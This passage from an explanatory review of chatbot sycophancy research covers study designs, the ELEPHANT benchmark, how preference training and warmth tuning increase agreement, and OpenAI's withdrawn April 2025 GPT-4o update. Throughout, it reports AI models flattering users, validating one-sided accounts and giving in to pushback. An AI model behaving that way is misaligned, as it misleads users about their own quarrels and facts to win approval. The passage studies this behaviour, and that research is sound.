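Experiments remove people's everyday choices about when to use a chatbot, while researchers using surveys struggle to separate the effects of those choices from the effects of the chatbot. No single method can therefore settle the dispute between the four views. Results also often depend on details such as what the researchers compared the chatbot with.

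### Imagined quarrels and real ones

An experiment with a written scenario, or vignette, gives researchers the most control. In Cheng and colleagues' imagined disputes, everyone assigned the same version of a story read the same reply, so the researchers could change the reply's tone without changing its verdict. That is hard to do in a real conversation, but participants in the experiment had nothing at stake. The researchers also used only four stories, which they picked because Reddit readers blamed the narrator and GPT-4o did not. The stories are useful for studying the effect of a doubtful verdict, but they are not a representative sample of the quarrels people take to chatbots.

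A live chat about a participant's own quarrel is closer to ordinary use, but not everyone has a suitable one. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people for their live-chat experiment and turned away 881 who could not recall a conflict very similar to one of the examples. They also looked for fairly low-stakes conflicts, partly to spare people distress, so the results apply better to minor disputes, such as an argument over a party guest list, than to serious ones, such as a divorce.

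### What researchers compare an agreeable chatbot with

These experiments measure each effect by comparing two chatbots, so the result depends on both. Cheng and colleagues' live chats compared an approving chatbot with a disapproving one, so they cannot separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because they found that people often interpreted neutral replies as approval. For example, someone who asks whether an angry message was a mistake, and receives tips for a calmer conversation next time, may well conclude that the message was fine.

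Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. Language models tend to agree with users even when not instructed to, so the researchers had the model revise each of the neutral chatbot's replies to remove any validating language. They then ran an experiment with 1,099 people to test whether agreement turns users against the other person in a conflict. After a single conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than the neutral chatbot's users did. They also considered the other person's perspective just as much.

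These findings are compatible with Cheng and colleagues' results because the two teams measured different things. A user can feel more certain that they were right, and less willing to apologise, without blaming the friend more. The comparisons also differed. If people took the neutral replies as mild approval, Ibrahim and colleagues compared strong approval with mild approval, and we would expect a smaller gap. Removing the validating language makes this less likely, but a reply without praise can still leave the user's story unchallenged. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. If half the participants talked to each chatbot, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* = 0.17 and would probably have missed a difference half that size.

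Still, the experiment with 1,099 people is evidence against the idea that one agreeable conversation is enough to turn users against the people they quarrel with. It also makes it more plausible that some of the gap Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving chatbot, which may have reduced people's existing confidence. The number puzzle described earlier is better evidence that agreement distorts judgement more than a neutral source does, because random even numbers cannot come across as approval, whereas a neutral reply can.

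The right comparison depends on the decision a study is meant to inform. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot needs to compare those versions, while a person deciding whether to consult a chatbot at all needs a comparison with no chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues included a no-chatbot group in their three-week trial, but its members only completed surveys at the beginning and end, while everyone else also discussed a personal dilemma in each of 12 sessions. Any difference between this group and the others could therefore come from thinking about the dilemmas rather than from the AI. Adding a group that wrote about the same dilemmas in a diary would help separate these effects.

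### Trials that last for weeks

Trials that last for weeks can test whether effects build up, but some participants drop out. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, 15.7% of people with a chatbot did not finish all 12 sessions, and 10% of those without one did not complete both surveys. Drop-out rates did not differ significantly between the three chatbots, so comparisons among them are safer than comparisons with the group that had no chatbot.

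The researchers also had participants choose from 16 set topics. They designed these around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do harm in such cases. Ordinary users also ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets, so the trial probably overstates the effect of a typical conversation, though it may understate the effect on someone who confides in a chatbot for two hours every night. A three-week trial also cannot show whether the effects would grow or level off over a year.

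### How to read a small effect

Some of the main differences in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial were around *d* = 0.2, as was the daily relief from loneliness in De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment. To see what this means, imagine picking one person at random from each of two groups. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that the person from the higher-scoring group has the higher score is:

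Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.2 / 1.414) ≈ 0.56

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The chance is 56%, compared with 50% if the chatbot made no difference, so knowing which chatbot someone used would barely help predict their score.

A small average shift can have a larger effect on the number of people at the extremes. Suppose that 5% of people in the comparison group are seriously dissatisfied with their social lives. If a chatbot lowered everyone's satisfaction by *d* = 0.2, that share would rise to about 7.4%, or 24,000 more people per million users. But the average does not show whether everyone shifts equally. *d* could be the same if nine people in ten were unaffected and the tenth changed ten times as much.

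The value of *d* also depends on how much people's answers vary. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, a difference of 0.37 points on one seven-point measure gave *d* = 0.19, while a difference of 0.19 points on another gave *d* = 0.20. When they measured an outcome repeatedly, they divided the difference by the spread of people's averages rather than the spread of single answers. Averages vary less than single answers, so this tends to make *d* larger than in a one-off experiment.

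A simple experiment needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2). De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of a chatbot with a person had far fewer.

### Scoring sycophancy without a right answer

Researchers can look up whether Nice is the capital of France, but not who was at fault in a user's argument over a cancelled weekend. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) identifies five main approaches to measuring sycophancy and finds that the field lacks a systematic definition of it. Different measures can give opposite results. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, a benchmark that mainly tests whether models give in to users on factual questions, but the least sycophantic on another benchmark, ELEPHANT.

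ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, start from the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the self-image that a person wants to maintain in front of others. They test for four ways in which a chatbot can protect it:

- validation: affirming the user's feelings or perspective
- indirectness: hedging instead of giving clear guidance
- framing: accepting the user's description of the problem without question
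- moral sycophancy: taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is

To score validation, indirectness and framing, GPT-4o reads each reply and decides whether it contains the behaviour. Where human replies are available, the researchers subtract the human rate from the model's rate:

S = (1/n) × Σ(s_model − s_human)

Each *s* is 1 if the reply contains the behaviour and 0 if not, and *n* is the number of questions. On requests for advice, the models validated users in 72% of replies and people did so in 22%, which gives an average score of 0.50. The models accepted the user's framing more often, in 88% of replies, but the score is lower, at 0.28, because people did so in 60%.

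Three experts labelled 450 replies by hand, and GPT-4o matched their majority verdict at least 83% of the time for each behaviour. This agreement shows that GPT-4o can recognise validation fairly well, but not that the validation was a mistake. In one example, a mother asked how to be more confident when making friends, and a model reassured her that finding it hard was "completely normal". The benchmark counts this as validation, although Cheng and colleagues accept that such comfort can be helpful.

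The test for moral sycophancy does not require agreement about who was right. The researchers took Reddit conflicts in which readers had judged the poster not at fault, then used GPT-4o to rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent standards should not clear both people. Models cleared both at rates ranging from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for one of the Llama models.

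But a model that clears both people may simply be lenient towards whoever's side of the story it reads, whether or not that person is the user. The researchers also rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer describing their own behaviour. GPT-4o still cleared both sides in 35% of cases, down from 40%, and the largest Llama model did so in 68%, up from 67%. Much of the measured moral sycophancy may therefore be leniency towards the central character of a story. The models also had to choose between two verdicts, so they could not answer that both people had behaved reasonably.

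The way researchers access a model also affects its score. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through interfaces for software developers. Most of the public uses websites and apps, which often add hidden instructions or features such as memory. Klem and Peters ran ELEPHANT's Reddit tests on four models through both developer and public access. The table shows how often each model displayed social sycophancy, with all four kinds combined.

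| Model | Developer access | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Most published rates may therefore understate what the public encounters. DeepSeek is an exception, with a moral sycophancy rate of 82% through developer access and 43% on the website. Replies also varied between attempts. When Klem and Peters submitted the same post to a website three times, the scores for validation, indirectness and framing matched all three times in 76% of cases. Averages over a thousand posts were much more stable. Klem and Peters also warn against treating Reddit's verdicts as objective moral truth, since those verdicts come from one online community.

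### Sorting real conversations automatically

Anthropic's study of personal guidance used real conversations with Claude, so it can show where sycophancy occurs in practice. The rate was highest in conversations about spirituality, at 38%. However, even a fairly accurate classifier can give misleading results when sycophancy is uncommon.

Suppose 90 out of 1,000 conversations (9%) are sycophantic. Suppose also that a classifier correctly flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of the others (its specificity).

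| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 90 sycophantic conversations | 81 | 9 |
| 910 other conversations | 91 | 819 |

The classifier flags 172 conversations, or about 17%, which is nearly double the true rate. Of those flags, 91 are wrong, or 53%.

Anthropic's figure of 9% is the share that its classifier flagged, which may differ from the true rate. A classifier with 90% specificity would flag 10% of conversations even if none were sycophantic, so Anthropic's must be more specific than the one in the example. If its sensitivity were 90% and its specificity 95%, the true rate would be:

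(0.09 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) ≈ 4.7%

The same correction would reduce the figure for relationship conversations only from 25% to 23.5%, so the gap between relationships and guidance in general would grow. This assumes that the classifier is equally accurate on every topic. If it sometimes mislabels sympathy as sycophancy, it will probably make more errors in conversations about break-ups than about pensions.

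Transcripts also leave out what users do next. In Anthropic's study, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, such as from family, friends or professionals. The company points out that it cannot tell from the transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing users afterwards.

### When a company changes its chatbot

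A product change can serve as a natural experiment because it alters the chatbot for reasons outside users' control. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and its developer had to withdraw it (Tamai and Dan, 2026, *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*). Users had not asked for the change, so their own needs could not explain why the chatbot suddenly flattered them more. Researchers with access to usage records could check whether people returned more often during the update and less often after it was withdrawn.

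It would be hard to draw firm conclusions from comparing how people use a chatbot before and after an update, because news about a flattering chatbot may also change how people use it. If the company gave the update to everyone at once, there would be no comparison group. Giving some randomly chosen users the new version weeks before others would provide much stronger evidence.

Companies also tend to change several things at once. In tests based on difficult past conversations, Anthropic found about half as much sycophancy in Claude Opus 4.7's relationship guidance as in Opus 4.6's, but it could not say how much of the improvement came from the training against sycophancy described earlier.

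### Surveys and interviews

Surveys are the most practical way to find out how many people confide in chatbots, but they are weak evidence about causes. Tamai and Dan describe a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned chatbot conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. A survey would have detected only the link with heavy use, and many readers would have blamed the chatbot.

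Interviews can uncover experiences that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire, but they are poor at showing how common those experiences are. Yun and colleagues' month-long study had 22 interviewees. If 5% of users have had an experience, there is about a one in three chance that it will not come up in a group that size. People may also misjudge why they feel as they do. A user who believes a chatbot made them more confident might have gained that confidence anyway from a new job.

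### Simulated users

Tamai and Dan avoided the difficulties of studying people by building a virtual classroom of 20 simulated students. The students chat and quarrel, and when stressed they may consult a friend or a chatbot. A language model processes each conversation with the chatbot and sets how much the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance and dependence on AI change. The researchers simulated ten different classrooms, and in all ten, students with an affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant than those with no chatbot.

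The rules of the simulation help produce this result. Self-reliance could never fall without a chatbot, because every other way of dealing with a worry increased it. The affirming chatbot's small benefit for stress became a small harm when the researchers scaled down the changes made by the evaluating model. That model's scores also depended partly on being given a label for the student's type of problem. Tamai and Dan state that their results do not measure effects on human users.

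Simulations are more useful for testing whether an argument is sound. Chandra and colleagues used a simulated user to show that a chatbot can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. This result does not depend on how closely the simulated user resembles a real person, but experiments are needed to measure how often real people are misled in the same way.

### Who takes part, and with which chatbot

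Most of the experiments rely on paid volunteers from online panels. Ibrahim and colleagues paid a median of $12 an hour, plus a $10 bonus for finishing the three-week trial. Pay keeps people in a study when they might otherwise have stopped using an irritating chatbot. This limits what a trial can show about voluntary use, which is central to any claim about dependence.

Participants mostly report their own feelings and behaviour. Someone who has just spent 20 minutes with an agreeable chatbot may rate everything more generously, or guess what the researchers hope to find. Records of what people do, such as how often they message friends, would avoid some of these problems, but they are harder to collect and raise more privacy concerns.

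Both Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited only people in the US, and ELEPHANT tests models mainly in English. The surveys of attachment anxiety and loneliness discussed earlier came from China. If the results of a Chinese survey and an American experiment differ, the cause might be the method, the culture or both. Ideas about politeness are especially likely to vary between cultures, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that critics consider theories of "face" too Western.

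These studies often use old chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments between January and April 2026 with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The model's age matters less in such experiments than in estimates of how often chatbots agree, because the researchers instruct the chatbot to agree and people's reactions to approval probably change slowly. But newer models may be more persuasive, and users may learn to discount their praise.

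### The ethics of assigning people to a flattering chatbot

Researchers who suspect that flattery is harmful have to expose people to it to test this. Cheng and colleagues limited the risk by choosing low-stakes conflicts, and explained afterwards that they had assigned the chatbot's stance and that it was not a real judgement. Their agreeing chatbot endorsed users about as often as commercial ones did, so participants faced little that they would not have met in everyday use. The disapproving chatbot may have been harder on people, because it treated their behaviour in real quarrels as morally unacceptable.

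A trial lasting months would carry more risk than a short one, and explaining the study to participants at the end could not repair a friendship that had broken down. Researchers would also have good reason to exclude people in severe distress, who might be among those most affected. One solution is to use an ordinary commercial chatbot as the agreeable version and compare it with a more balanced one, so that nobody receives more flattery than they could already get elsewhere.

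### A trial that could separate the four views

The most informative design would vary agreement and warmth separately. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four chatbots: agreeable and warm, agreeable and plain, balanced and warm, or balanced and plain. A fifth group would write about the same topics in a diary. Everyone would answer questions about loneliness, attachment anxiety and distress before the trial.

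After a month of scheduled conversations, participants would use their chatbot as much as they liked for several more months. During that time they would have to stop for a week at an unexpected point, having agreed in advance that this might happen. To measure judgement, the researchers would ask both people in a quarrel for their account, and an independent panel would decide how much each was at fault. The researchers could then check the accuracy of participants' own verdicts against the panel's, which was impossible in Cheng and colleagues' live chats.

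| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Agreement distorts judgement | Users of agreeable chatbots judge themselves more leniently than the panel does, and by more than users of balanced ones |
| Humanlike behaviour creates attachment | Users of warm chatbots return more often and miss them more during the break, even when the chatbot is balanced |
| Chatbots give real support | Chatbot users feel better than diary writers, including on days without a conversation |
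| Users' own needs explain most of the effect | Loneliness and distress at the start predict later use and wellbeing much better than the type of chatbot does |

More than one of these results could occur. About 780 participants across the four chatbots would give an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect of agreement of *d* = 0.2. The trial could also test whether agreement has a larger effect when the chatbot is warm, but detecting a difference of the same size between its effects in warm and plain chatbots would take about 3,100 participants. With a diary group of 780, the trial would be nearly three times the size of Ibrahim and colleagues', before allowing for dropouts.

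Independent researchers could run such a trial with a model that anyone can download. To find out whether the results hold for the chatbots people already use, they would need the companies to vary those products and share the data.

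## Why chatbots agree, and what in a conversation makes it worse

A chatbot may side with a user against a friend who cancelled plans because its training rewarded agreement, or because the user described the events in a way that supported only that conclusion. How much each contributes matters because developers control the training, while users control how they describe the events.

### How training can turn a slight preference into a habit

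The usual explanation is that preference training passes the raters' leanings on to the chatbot. If raters choose the agreeable reply slightly more often than it deserves, the scoring model learns to favour agreement and so does the chatbot, even though nobody intended it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in data that Anthropic had used in training. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, and then calculated how well each feature predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But raters also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

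Training can magnify a preference of that size. Under the scoring formula given earlier, a reply that wins 56% of comparisons scores ln(0.56 / 0.44) ≈ 0.24 points more than its rival. Developers usually tune a chatbot to raise its score while penalising it for straying too far from its starting point. If β is the strength of that penalty, and the chatbot has only an agreeing and a disagreeing reply to choose from, the ideal result of the tuning is:

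new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.24 / β)

Suppose the chatbot agreed 20% of the time at first (odds of 0.25). With β = 0.2 it would end up agreeing about 45% of the time, and with β = 0.1 about 73%. These values of β are only illustrations, and real training seldom reaches the ideal result. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical analysis of preference training, finds more generally that sycophancy increases when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among high-scoring replies. The same method should therefore reduce sycophancy if honest disagreement scores better.

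Raters can favour a sycophantic reply even when it does not flatter them. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts based on 266 common misconceptions and asked people to choose between a reply that corrected the error and a persuasive one that endorsed it. The raters did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The scoring model used to train Claude 2 had the same weakness, and for the hardest misconceptions it gave the sycophantic reply the higher score 45% of the time.

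### How far the training account holds

Sharma and colleagues also found evidence that preference training is not the only cause. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 on its scoring model, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage. When the researchers instead used the scoring model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

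*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through 13 versions of fairly small models, from the first stage of training to the released product. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with someone's claim about the answer. Even models that had learned only to continue text shifted towards the claim, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But these models mostly kept their answer when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every version with further training gave in more often than the model it came from.

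Deferring to a claim therefore seems to come from the text that models first learn from, while giving in to an objection seems to come from later training. That later training includes examples of good replies as well as ratings, so ratings may not be the only cause. Earlier studies also disagree about how easily models give in before this later training, and results from a factual quiz may not apply to a quarrel.

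Newer data suggest that raters' preference for agreement is weak overall but can be strong on questions where agreement is least appropriate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three large sets of human ratings. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

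| Ratings | Who chose | All claims by users | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Paid workers playing the user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public site | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference came from cases where the user was right, so agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena, where people vote on replies to their own messages, is the exception that matters most for personal advice. These voters may have been easier on replies that excused them, but the three projects also differed in their questions and models, so comparing them cannot confirm this.

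Removing flattering examples from the training data might not prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model became more sycophantic after training on data in which the preferred replies agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). The effect appeared to come from many examples that each contributed a little, none of which a person would have flagged.

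Developers also use AI models as raters, and the grading rules they give them can reward agreement by accident. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write rules for 20 values they expected to favour sycophancy. The rule for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". They then trained some copies of a small Llama model on these rules and others on rules for the opposite values. The first group agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies and the second in 36.9%. The gap was modest even though they had chosen the values to produce one, and 20 randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

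### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example of feedback making a chatbot more sycophantic is the new version of GPT-4o that OpenAI gave ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen enough problems to change the chatbot's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

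The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and recent data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It first explained, in a statement reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The user in the quarrel would probably have given the chatbot a thumbs-up that evening, long before learning why the friend had cancelled.

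The checks before release had a similar weakness. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

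OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not publish tests of removing each change. The episode is still good evidence that training can either increase or reduce sycophancy, because according to the company, the older reward had been limiting it.

### Whether a chatbot can be warm without agreeing

Companies often want to make a chatbot friendlier without making it more agreeable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this is possible. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

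| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 points |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 points |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions wrongly, depending on the test. The paper's abstract gives the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, but no test had an average increase above 8.6, so the larger figures presumably describe the worst-affected models and conditions. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) uses the myth that coughing can prevent a heart attack as an example. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

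The retraining itself did not cause the problem. When the researchers trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold style, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

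However, the researchers trained the models to use validating language as well as empathy and informality, so the training may have taught them some agreement directly. The experiment shows that a common way of making a chatbot friendlier can also make it sycophantic, but not that every way must. The researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, though they did not test this.

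Warmth and agreement also interact to affect how users perceive a chatbot. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either adapted its opinion to the user's or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, from 1 to 7.

| Tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Presented both sides |
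|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Sun and Wang found that agreement seemed less authentic with praise than without it, and they linked these ratings statistically to differences in trust. If the pattern holds, a company could make a sycophantic chatbot's agreement more convincing by removing the compliments. That would fit the finding that people mistake a neutral, academic tone for objectivity.

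The evidence is thin, though. The combination of tone and opinion explained only about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for friendliness and similar qualities and the neutral ones 4.81. The conversations lasted about six minutes and covered a subject that few people take as personally as a quarrel with a friend.

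### Pushback and one-sided stories

Chatbots have long given in too easily when users object. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions after a user challenged its answer. Anthropic's study of personal guidance found a milder effect, with a sycophancy rate of 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

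Anthropic partly attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship advice (25%) to users pushing back more often, but judging by its own figures, this appears to explain only a small part of it. If pushback raises the rate from 9% to 18%, increasing the share of users who push back from 15% to 21% would add only about half a percentage point (0.06 × 9). Pushback would need to have a much larger effect in relationship conversations than elsewhere to explain much of the gap. The figures also do not show that pushback causes sycophancy, since people may argue most about questions on which Claude was already likely to give way.

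One-sided stories are a more plausible explanation. A user asking about a pension has little reason to leave out facts, but one describing a quarrel may not know the other person's reasons, or may not want to mention them. Anthropic found that some users supplied a lot of one-sided detail, and that Claude helped others read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness when they asked. A chatbot that defers to the prompt has nothing to weigh against the user's account in these conversations.

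Models also tend to treat these users as wanting reassurance. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe what the writers of various messages wanted. When the writers asked for personal advice or described conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers.

People expect reassurance less often from a chatbot than from another person. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues showed participants questions that hinted at a wish for validation. When the question was for another person, participants thought the writer mainly wanted comfort or reassurance in 94% of cases, but when they imagined putting it to an AI, they expected that kind of support in only 58%. Differences in how the researchers worded the two tasks may account for part of the gap, although a further test with more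 closely matched wording found a difference in the same direction. The researchers suggest that models learned from conversations between people and do not allow for this difference.

### The wording of the message

How a user phrases a message also affects sycophancy. For *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable yes-or-no questions and turned each into ten matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two AI graders scored the replies for sycophancy. Questions produced almost none, while statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Scores rose as the user sounded more certain, and "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "the user is convinced".

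Part of this difference comes from how the researchers measured sycophancy. A chatbot can hardly agree with an opinion that the user has not expressed, so a bare question is bound to score low. Asking a question also does little to prevent sycophancy if the user tells a slanted story with it. Posts on r/AmITheAsshole ask a question by design, yet models still sided with about half of the posters whom readers had blamed. Asking "Was my friend inconsiderate?" is probably better than stating that they were, but the details the user gives before the question may matter more.

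Users also signal whether they are open to disagreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, 14 models agreed inappropriately in an average of 34% of replies to users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% of replies to users who seemed open to it.

### Long conversations and stored memory

Yao and colleagues cite several studies in which models reversed more of their answers after repeated objections over many turns. However, length alone does not seem to increase agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a conversation of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before each test message. A personal conversation raised inappropriate agreement by around 2 percentage points, even when it came from a different user, whereas one about mathematics, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points.

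A short profile of the user had a larger effect. Many chatbots store notes about a person and add them to later conversations. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average. All 14 models showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The increase may be smaller in everyday use, because the users were fictional and the researchers had designed each message to encourage agreement with that particular person.

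*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence from real users. In two weeks of conversations from 38 people, memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement. OpenAI has reported that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. A chatbot that remembers a user's earlier complaints about a friend may therefore side with the user more strongly when they complain again, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

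### What reduces sycophancy

Building on their findings about wording, Dubois and colleagues had a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. This reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model rewrote the statement, so that the answering model never saw the original. Users can do the same by asking a neutral question in a new chat. But the researchers tested short opinions on subjects such as hobbies and health. A long account of a quarrel would be harder to rewrite, because someone has to decide which details are fair.

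Cheng, Sieh and colleagues found that making models state their assumptions about what the user wanted sometimes made them more socially sycophantic. A model that has written that the user needs emotional support may then provide it.

The researchers had more success when they changed the models' internal numbers, using the same kind of steering vector that Kirk and colleagues used to adjust warmth. In two Llama models, they found directions that corresponded to assumptions such as "the user is seeking emotional support". Steering the models away from these assumptions made their replies less validating and less evasive. This lowered an automatic rating of reply quality by about 10% at most, whereas steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by more than 50%.

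When the researchers strengthened the assumption that the user wanted objectivity, the models also unexpectedly hedged more. Steering had little effect on factual sycophancy, perhaps because a model cannot correct an error if it lacks the relevant knowledge. Some users want comfort, so a developer who applied the same setting to everyone would serve those users badly.

Anthropic instead trained Claude on situations where it had gone wrong. It invented relationship scenarios in which users push back as real users do, for example by criticising Claude's first assessment. To test the result, the company had the new models continue real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic, treating the earlier replies as their own. This makes it harder to change course, because Claude tends to stay consistent within a conversation. The halving of sycophancy in relationship guidance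 mentioned earlier was measured with this test, and Opus 4.7 also improved in other areas. When one user asked whether some text messages seemed clingy, Opus 4.7 said they did not but pointed out the anxious thoughts the user had mentioned elsewhere.

The halving may overstate the improvement in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, which puts those models at a disadvantage. The test also does not measure how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in a typical conversation.

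### Whether companies' figures are comparable

Anthropic's overall figure of 9% may not hold for later Claude models. It is also of little use for comparing Claude with ChatGPT, because OpenAI gave no rate in its account of the GPT-4o update.

A chatbot's sycophancy score can depend on which model grades its replies. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same replies, and Sonnet consistently gave higher ratings. A company that grades its chatbot with its own model could therefore get a different score from a competitor that tests the same chatbot with a different model.

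Independent researchers can run the same test on several companies' models. When given no user profile, the 14 models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study agreed inappropriately in 0.2% to 48% of replies. But the ranking of models may depend on the questions asked. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, found that the choice of question mattered more than the choice of model. In single exchanges, the odds of a sycophantic reply were about 67 times as high for a question especially likely to draw sycophancy as for an average question, but only about three times as high for an especially sycophantic model as for an average model. Two companies could therefore both report a rate of 5% and still have very different chatbots if one had tested mainly questions about pensions and the other mainly questions about quarrels.

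## Does regular use make people less lonely or more?

A conversation with a chatbot can relieve loneliness for a few hours, but the user in the quarrel might keep having such conversations for months. The relief could add up, or the habit could make the user less likely to ring a friend. Chatbots might also have little effect on loneliness, and lonely people might simply use them more.

In randomised trials that followed people for two weeks or more, ordinary chatbots have had little or no detectable effect on loneliness. In surveys, people who use chatbots for company tend to be lonelier or less happy than others. Differences in what the studies compared explain much of this apparent conflict.

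### Who has emotional conversations with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combines an analysis of everyday use with a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. For the analysis, the researchers used automatic classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language and requests for support. They compared "power users" of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversations, with a random sample of people who used it. Power users had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

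Even among roughly 6,000 power users, most people rarely or never showed most of these signs. They were concentrated in about a tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most users' conversations stayed about as emotional over the study period, but a small group's became more emotional and another's less. An average across all users would therefore give little information about the people most likely to be affected.

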